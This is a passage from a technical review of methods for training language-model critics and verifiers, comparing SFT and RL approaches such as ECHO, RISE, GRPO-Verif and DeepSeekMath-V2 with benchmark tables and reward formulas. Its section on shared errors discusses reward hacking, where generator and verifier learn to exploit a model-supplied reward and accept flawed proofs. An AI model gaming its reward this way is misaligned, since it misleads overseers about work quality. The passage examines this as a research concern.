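| Two-stage RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 75.9 | 87.4 | 56.7 | 69.9 |

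A critic that rejected everything would score 63.1% on the MATH verdicts. The SFT critic scored only 3.4 points higher, while the two-stage RL critic scored almost 20 points higher. The two-stage RL critic also helped a 7-billion-parameter student more on MATH. The student scored 45.7% without a critic, 51.8% after refinement with the SFT critic, and 58.4% after refinement with the two-stage RL critic.

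On MATH, the first stage raised the smaller critic's verdict accuracy from 66.5% to 78.7%, but the refinement score rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. The second stage added 4.1 points to verdict accuracy and 2.7 to refinement. The first stage trained the critic on its own text, yet it produced the same imbalance that Tang and colleagues saw after SFT. Training toward correct verdicts can therefore improve verdicts much more than repairs whoever writes the critiques, so this imbalance is not specific to off-policy training.

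Xi and colleagues also tested the critics after giving them the correct verdicts, which Wu and Raghunathan did not do with their fine-tuned verifier. Every critic's refinement score rose, and the two-stage critic still scored higher than the SFT critic. So the SFT critic gave worse feedback as well as worse verdicts, though only the two-stage critic had been trained directly, through RL, on whether revisions succeeded.

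### When the second attempt does the work

Refinement also has a weakness as a measure, because a generator may improve its answer just by trying again. Xi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter critic with a generator distilled from R1 on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions. The generator got 21.6% right at first. The SFT critic's verdicts were right only 24.4% of the time, little better than accepting every answer, and it cannot have rejected more than 31% of the wrong solutions. Yet the generator got 29.8% right after refinement. Two-stage RL raised the critic's verdict accuracy to 51.1%, but the score after refinement only to 30.4%. With a different generator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, refinement with the SFT critic added just 0.25 points on the same questions.

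Most of the 8-point gain therefore probably came from the second attempt. Wu and Raghunathan control for this with a fixed message that the solution appears to be wrong, which prompts another attempt without offering any help. Xi and colleagues compare their SFT critic with no critic, so its 7-point gain on MATH could be much smaller against an untrained critic, the comparison in which Wu and Raghunathan found no gain.

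The measure becomes harder still to interpret when the critic writes the corrected solution itself. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter critic, distilled from R1, to correct another model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Initially, 23.3% of the answers were right, and this fell to 20.0% after the critic corrected them without further training. SFT on the critic's own filtered critiques raised the score to 33.3%, and SFT on critiques by R1 raised it to 40.0%. The teacher's critiques worked better here, but the difference is only two problems. Before SFT, the critic could solve 55.6% of these problems by itself, so it would have done better to ignore the answers it was judging. The score therefore depends both on how well the critic judges an answer and on whether it starts again from scratch.

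Even two tests of verdicts can give conflicting results. Khalifa and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning improved their 14-billion-parameter verifier on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench. But when Tang and colleagues scored critics on finding the first faulty step, the same verifier scored 59.3, lower than the 63.6 of the model it was fine-tuned from. Their standard prompt may have lowered the verifier's score because it was trained on a different format.

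These differences reconcile many of the reports, because SFT succeeded most clearly at grading or choosing solutions and failed most clearly at repairing them. Luo and colleagues' terminal agents, which could test their repairs, are an exception. The choice of measure also cannot fully explain Wu and Raghunathan's result, because much better verdicts should have produced at least a small gain in their loop. They do not report the fine-tuned verifier's verdict accuracy, which would show whether it had learned to judge without improving the loop's results.

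### Short verdicts and long critiques

If SFT fails because the student drifts from the teacher's text, a verifier that writes only a verdict should be less affected than one that writes a long critique first. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta et al., 2026) reports a result consistent with this. A 9-billion-parameter student had to decide whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a statement. It was right 74.7% of the time before training, 79.7% after SFT on verdicts with reasons and quotations, and 89.6% after SFT on verdicts alone.

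Drift from a teacher's text is unlikely to explain the difference, because the student had written 80% of the reasons itself. The loss may explain it. Bare verdicts averaged 71 characters and full answers 1,294, so most of the loss on a full answer came from the reasons and quotations. Nayakanti and colleagues also trained each version only once.

*Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) found the opposite in models that learned to predict human ratings. SFT on ratings alone left the model slightly worse than before training, while SFT that included reasoning traces did better. In Kang and colleagues' verifiers for terminal commands, written reasoning helped at two model sizes but not at the third.

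A judge's own critique can mislead it even without SFT. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used untrained judges to reward other models during training on medical and scientific questions. Judges that gave the verdict first and the critique second produced the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was largest with the weaker judge, perhaps because writing a bad critique first had influenced its verdict. But judges that wrote no critique did about as well as those that wrote one first, winning eight comparisons, losing seven and tying one. Together, these experiments do not support a general rule that short verdicts survive SFT better than long critiques.

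## Training a critic alongside the student it judges

Wu and Raghunathan trained a verifier on one generator's errors, then froze it while the generator kept learning. But a student's errors change as it improves. Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained on its own old mistakes got better at correcting those but worse at correcting its new ones. If critics go out of date in the same way, a developer has to keep training the critic and student together.

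### A critic that keeps up with its agent

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained agents in four simulated environments. The agents shopped on a website (WebShop), did household chores (ALFWorld), ran science experiments (SciWorld) and answered questions by searching documents (DeepSearch). The method, called ECHO, trains an agent and a separate critic, both built from the same model. One training step goes as follows:

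1. The agent attempts a task, and an automatic scorer gives the attempt a score $s_o$ between 0 and 1.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score, then writes eight critiques of one or two suggestions each.
3. The agent tries the task again eight times, once with each critique, and each retry gets a score $s_r$.
4. GRPO makes the better retries more probable in the agent, and the critiques that led to them more probable in the critic.

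The reward for a critique is

$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}.$$

The critic's reward is 0.05 when the agent's score rises from 0.1 to 0.15, but 0.29 when it rises from 0.9 to 0.95. The critic therefore still has an incentive to look for small faults once the agent's attempts are good. Because the critic is shown the score, ECHO tests its feedback but not its ability to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

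Li and colleagues compared ECHO with ordinary GRPO, which uses no critic, and with a version of ECHO that froze the critic and changed nothing else. The table gives the agents' final scores.

| Environment | 4 billion: no critic | Frozen | Updated | 7 billion: no critic | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 | 83.55 | 84.99 | 89.97 |
| ALFWorld | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 | 89.50 | 92.50 | 93.75 |
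| SciWorld | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 | 81.24 | 72.19 | 85.63 |
| DeepSearch | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 | 42.25 | 42.50 | 46.75 |

The updated critic won all eight comparisons. On SciWorld, agents did worse with the frozen critic than with no critic. On WebShop, the smaller agent did well early in training with the frozen critic, but its progress slowed and the agent with the updated critic overtook it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the agent's errors changing from coarse ones that general advice can fix to subtle ones that it can't. The updated critic's advice also became more specific. On WebShop, general guidance fell from 62% of its critiques early in training to 9% late on, while critiques that pointed to a precise error rose from 13% to 42%.

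To measure how errors changed during training, Li and colleagues collected failed attempts from three phases, had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure, and mapped the descriptions by similarity. The typical failures changed a lot on WebShop and DeepSearch, but less clearly on ALFWorld and SciWorld, where the phases partly overlapped. Freezing the critic lowered performance most on SciWorld, by 13 to 14 points. If this drift were the reason a frozen critic does worse, the largest drops should have been on WebShop and DeepSearch. Li and colleagues suggest that a stale critic gives more off-target advice in complex environments and that the agent follows that advice too closely.

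Much of the difference may simply come from the frozen critic never having been trained. Li and colleagues describe no training of the critic before they froze it, so it was probably just the original model. If so, the comparison shows that training a critic helps, but not that the training has to continue. Training a critic for half the run and then freezing it would test whether continued training adds anything.

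*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) has the same limitation, since its frozen verifier stayed at the level of the original model. Freezing the verifier lowered the generator's results on all five benchmarks. The frozen verifier's error rate also rose during training. This is better evidence that a fixed verifier can fall behind, because the verifier had not changed, so the solutions must have become harder for it to judge.

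*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. Its critic was trained and then frozen, and the critic's scores were the only reward for an agent working on machine-learning problems. On the two problems tracked over time, the agent generally kept improving for up to 160 steps. A frozen critic can evidently stay useful for a while, although an updated one might have done better.

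### Critics matched to one writer

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, studied creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. They first tested whether a good critique helps every generator equally. When a larger critic replaced a smaller one, a judge model rated the critiques higher, but the same generator's revisions hardly improved. A larger generator followed the same critiques more closely than a smaller one and gained more from them.

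They therefore trained a critic for one particular generator. Both were copies of Qwen3-8B. The critic writes four critiques of a draft, and the generator revises the draft once with each. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads everything and scores the critique from 1 to 10, based on whether it found a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it and whether that aspect of the text improved. GRPO trains the critic on these scores. The generator then trains by DPO on pairs of a draft and a better revision, so that its first drafts become more like its revisions. The critic trains again on the new generator's drafts, for three rounds in all.

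On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, the generator scored 72.33 before training. It reached 75.41 with critiques from an untrained gpt-oss-120B, 75.96 with a critic trained in a single stage, and 76.72 with the three alternating rounds on the same amount of data. The alternating version's advantage was clearer in human ratings, where raters preferred its text on 36 of 50 prompts and the single-stage version's on 5.

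Updating therefore added 0.76 points to a gain of 3.63. The added points may not come from the critic, because the generator in the alternating version also trained on revisions of its own recent drafts, while all the drafts in the single-stage version came from the original model. Kim and colleagues did not test fresh drafts with a fixed critic.

They did test how much the match between critic and generator matters. Critics trained for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B raised the 8-billion-parameter generator's score by 2.29 and 2.75 points, compared with 3.63 for the critic trained for that generator. The Llama-3.2-3B critic therefore gave about 63% of the gain, even though it was trained for a much weaker model from another family. After a few rounds of training, a generator is probably closer to its earlier self than to Llama-3.2-3B, which would explain why updating the critic added so little.

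### One model in both roles

A critic can't fall behind its student if they are the same model and every update trains both skills. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues' generative verifiers already had a mixed objective of this kind in 2024, with one SFT loss for critiques and another for correct solutions, but their texts were fixed. In 2025, three groups did the same with RL on fresh samples. Their methods share these steps:

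1. The student writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A rule compares each final answer with the known answer, which gives the reward for solving.
3. Some or all of these solutions go into new prompts that ask the student whether they are right. The rule's result from step 2 serves as the label.
4. The student writes a critique and a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict matches the label.
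5. An update trains the student on both kinds of text, and the next solutions come from the updated student.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) call their version RISE in *Trust, But Verify*. A solution earns 1 if it is right, −0.5 if it is wrong and −1 if it lacks a properly marked answer. When the student judges a solution, it has to predict this score, and the same three rewards apply to its prediction. Each training step has 1,024 problems to solve and 128 solutions to judge.

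*From Solving to Verifying* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO-Verif, in which the student judges every solution once. For both tasks, the reward is 1 for a right response, −1 for a wrong one and −1.5 for an unreadable one, but judging has only a fifth of the weight of solving in the objective.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, store the student's solutions and delete those older than a set number of steps. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the reward for a correct verdict depends on the problem's difficulty.

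The table compares students trained on both tasks with students trained only to solve. All figures are percentages. The last column is the approximate verdict accuracy of a verifier that always gives the more common verdict.

| Method and student (billions) | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained on both | Verdicts: original model | Verdicts: trained to solve | Verdicts: trained on both | Same verdict every time |
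|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, 1.5 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 20.2 | 26.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| RISE, 3 | 32.5 | 33.5 | 25.3 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| RISE, 7 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 50.5 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 57.1 |
| GRPO-Verif, 3 | 38.4 | 38.5 | 16.2 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 61.5 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 7 (MATH500) | 81.4 | 83.6 | 73.2 | – | 87.2 | 83.6 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 1.5 (AIME 2024) | 37.7 | 43.0 | 38.0 | – | 56.7 | 57.0 |

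Learning to judge did not make any of the students worse at solving problems on these measures. The verdict figures are harder to interpret. In the RISE experiments, students trained only to solve gave correct verdicts slightly more often than correct solutions, as a verifier that accepts almost everything would. Training with RISE raised the smallest student's verdict accuracy by almost 48 points, but rejecting every solution would have scored about one point higher.

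However, the student had learned to do more than reject answers. It solved 54.6% of the MATH500 problems, so always accepting its answers would have been right 54.6% of the time, and always rejecting them 45.4%. Its actual verdicts were right 75.9% of the time, which implies a balanced accuracy of at least 73%. The larger RISE students also did clearly better than they would have by always giving the same verdict.

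GRPO-Verif's result is much weaker. Its verdict accuracy of 37.1% is about what a verifier would get by accepting every solution. Most of the 4.2-point improvement over training on solving alone comes from one of the four test sets, AMC23, where a 15-point gain amounts to six problems.

RISE also provides the most direct test of whether the solutions have to be fresh. Liu and colleagues trained another version that judged a fixed set of solutions, written by a student that had finished training on solving alone. Both versions had the same amount of judging practice, and in both the student wrote its own critiques. They solved problems about equally well, but verdict accuracy was significantly lower with the fixed solutions. The drop must therefore come from the solutions, though freshness was not the only difference between them. The fixed ones were written by a different model and, early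 in training, were better than the student's own.

Separately training a model to judge solutions may also keep that skill from declining as the model learns to solve problems. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that models trained by RL to solve problems got better at judging their own answers without the reasoning, but could get worse at judging full reasoning.

### Labels that lean one way

As a student improves, most of its solutions become right, and a verifier trained on them can do well by accepting everything. On hard problems the opposite happens. Chen and colleagues deal with this by choosing equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues change the reward instead. If a student wrote $G$ solutions to a problem, of which $G_c$ were right and $G_i$ wrong, the reward is

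$$\hat r_v = \begin{cases} 2G_i/G & \text{for accepting a right solution,}\\ 2G_c/G & \text{for rejecting a wrong one,}\\ 0 & \text{for a wrong verdict.}\end{cases}$$

If six of eight solutions are right, accepting a right one earns 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. A verifier that accepts all eight averages $6 \times 0.5/8 = 0.375$, and one that rejects all eight averages the same, $2 \times 1.5/8 = 0.375$. A perfect verifier averages 0.75, twice as much.

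But the published algorithm seems to undo this. GRPO divides the rewards for critiques of the same solution by their standard deviation, which cancels the weights. In the earlier example of two correct rejections among eight critiques, each would still get +1.73 if a rejection were worth 1.5 instead of 1. The weights then matter only when they are zero, which happens when the solutions to a problem are all right or all wrong. Those problems are dropped from the judging practice, but the imbalance in the others remains.

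The results fit this reading. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report verdict accuracy and an F1 score, which combines the share of correct solutions that the model accepted with the share of accepted solutions that were correct. These scores imply that the 7-billion-parameter student accepted about 99% of its correct MATH500 solutions but rejected only about a quarter of its wrong ones. Many of those wrong solutions were hard to catch, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model, rejected only about 40% of them. On AIME 2024, the smaller student rejected only about a fifth of its wrong solutions.

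Such a verifier can still help if its confidence varies. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took a majority vote over 16 answers, weighting each answer by the probability the verifier assigned to "Yes". For the larger student, this beat an ordinary majority vote by 0.6 to 3 points on four of five benchmarks and scored 2.7 points lower on the fifth.

Another remedy is to train the critic on comparisons, so that it can't give every solution the same verdict. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model both to solve problems and to compare pairs of solutions it has just generated. A model that scores solutions one at a time often gives high scores to plausible wrong ones, but a comparison makes it choose the better of the two. They report gains of 7% to 9% over both ordinary RL and joint training with single verdicts when the model picks among its own solutions. A comparison can't show that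 both solutions are wrong, so this method is better suited to choosing a solution than to deciding whether to keep revising one.

### From expert labels to automatic ones

All three joint methods need problems with known answers. A proof has no final answer to check, so Shao and colleagues started with human grading for DeepSeekMath-V2. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write the proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. A complete proof scored 1, a proof with minor gaps scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof scored 0.

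The verifier is trained by RL on these expert scores. If it gives a proof the score $s'$ and the expert gave $s$, it earns an accuracy reward of $1 - |s' - s|$. The model that grades the verifier's analyses, to discourage invented faults, was also trained on mathematicians' scores. The verifier's full reward is the accuracy reward multiplied by that model's grade.

The generator starts as a copy of the verifier. It writes a proof and then assesses it, and its reward is

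$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z.$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is the reward for the self-assessment, calculated like the verifier's own reward but with the verifier's score in place of an expert's. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a generator that called it perfect earns nothing, while one that reported the fatal flaw and described it properly earns 0.24. A complete proof with a sound assessment earns 1. But a flawed proof also earns 1 if both the verifier and the generator mistakenly score it as perfect, so the verifier has to improve as the generator does.

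That requires labels for the new proofs, and Shao and colleagues replaced the human labels in stages. At first, experts scored the proofs unaided. Then they worked from several analyses by the verifier, which pointed out possible faults. Finally, an automatic procedure did the labelling:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model checks several times whether the fault is real, and a majority decides.
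3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are left out.

In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced the experts entirely. It works because a weak verifier finds more flaws over repeated attempts. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses have a 99.9% chance. Training the verifier on the resulting labels then teaches it to find such flaws in a single analysis.

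### Shared errors and outside checks

Repeated verification doesn't help with a flaw that the verifier never finds. The automatic procedure would give a proof with such a flaw a score of 1, the verifier would learn to accept similar proofs, and the generator would earn full reward for writing them. The generator and verifier would increasingly agree while both were wrong. Since each generator starts as a copy of the verifier, they are likely to miss the same flaws.

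Shao and colleagues reply that the automatic labels agreed well with the experts' judgments in quality checks, though they give no figure. Experts also graded the finished model's competition proofs, which is stronger evidence because it comes from outside the training loop. But their verifier graded the proofs for 91 problems of their own and for problems considered for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

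Known answers prevent the worst of this in the joint methods, because the student gets no reward for convincing itself that a wrong final answer is right. But all three methods still reward a right verdict reached for a wrong reason, so known answers don't ensure that the reasoning is sound.

Where a model supplies the reward, the student and critic may learn to produce whatever that model scores highly, even if it isn't better. To check for this, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 of the training revisions. Its top-scoring critique matched gpt-oss-120B's on 89.5% of prompts. The two judges could still share a bias, but the human raters also preferred the alternating version, which makes that a less likely explanation of the gains. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ECHO's agent and critic depend on one source of rewards and could both learn to exploit its faults. They suggest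 that a single model could give both the scores and the critiques, which would simplify training but remove the separation between scorer and critic that now offers some protection.

Liu and colleagues expect RISE to work wherever a rule can check answers. They also suggest that a student trained this way could later supply its own labels for problems without known answers. They have not tried this, and a student that accepts its own wrong answers would train on them.

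Generating fresh samples also takes time. ECHO took 11% to 25% longer per step than GRPO without a critic, mostly because the retries had longer prompts. Li and colleagues consider this modest for the improvement. They also compared retries with and without critiques to check that the gain did not come from the extra attempts. Late in training on WebShop, retries with critiques scored 7.5 points higher than the first attempt, while retries without them scored 0.2 points higher. GRPO-Verif adds a critique for every solution, which Wang, Liu and colleagues name as its main limitation, and they propose using smaller verification modules. RISE limits the extra computation by judging only a small share of the solutions. When Liu and colleagues increased that share, verdict accuracy kept rising, so a developer can use more computation to get better judgment.

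### The methods side by side

The table covers the main training methods discussed so far. "Reference" means a known answer or solution for each problem.

| Method | Who writes the solution | Who writes the critique | Training signal | Fresh data | What must be available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on critiques, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues | Mostly another model | Teacher | Teacher's tokens | None | References for the teacher |
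| ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues | Another model | Teacher | Teacher's tokens, filtered by step | None | Human labels for each step |
| Handover, Luo and colleagues | Student | Teacher | Teacher's tokens in successful runs | None | Stronger teacher, automatic grader |
| CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues | ChatGPT, with bugs added by people | Critic | Reward model based on human ratings | Critiques | Skilled contractors |
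| SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues | Student | Nobody; the student revises directly | Reward for right attempts and repairs | Every step | References |
| Self-trained verification, Wu and Raghunathan | Student's original model | Student | Teacher's token probabilities, reward for verdicts | Critiques | References |
| RefCritic, Tang and colleagues | Fixed generator | Teacher, then critic | Teacher's tokens, then rewards for verdicts and repairs | Critiques, in the RL stage | References |
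| Critique-RL, Xi and colleagues | Fixed generator | Another model, then critic | SFT, then rewards for verdicts and repairs | Critiques, in the RL stages | References |
| Judging only, Chen and colleagues | Student | Student | Reward for verdicts | Every step | References |
| RISE, Liu and colleagues | Student | Student | Rewards for answers and verdicts | Every step | References |
| Joint training with a store, Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Student, in recent steps | Student | Rewards for answers and verdicts | Critiques every step, solutions slightly older | References |
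| GRPO-Verif, Wang, Liu and colleagues | Student | Student | Rewards for answers and verdicts | Every step | References |
| ECHO, Li and colleagues | Agent in training | Critic | Agent's score after a retry | Every step | Environment that scores attempts |
| Matched critics, Kim and colleagues | Generator in training | Critic | Judge's score for critique and revision | New generator in each of three rounds | Strong judge model |
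| DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues | Generator in training | Verifier | Proof labels and a grade for the analysis | New proofs in each round | Expert scores at the start |
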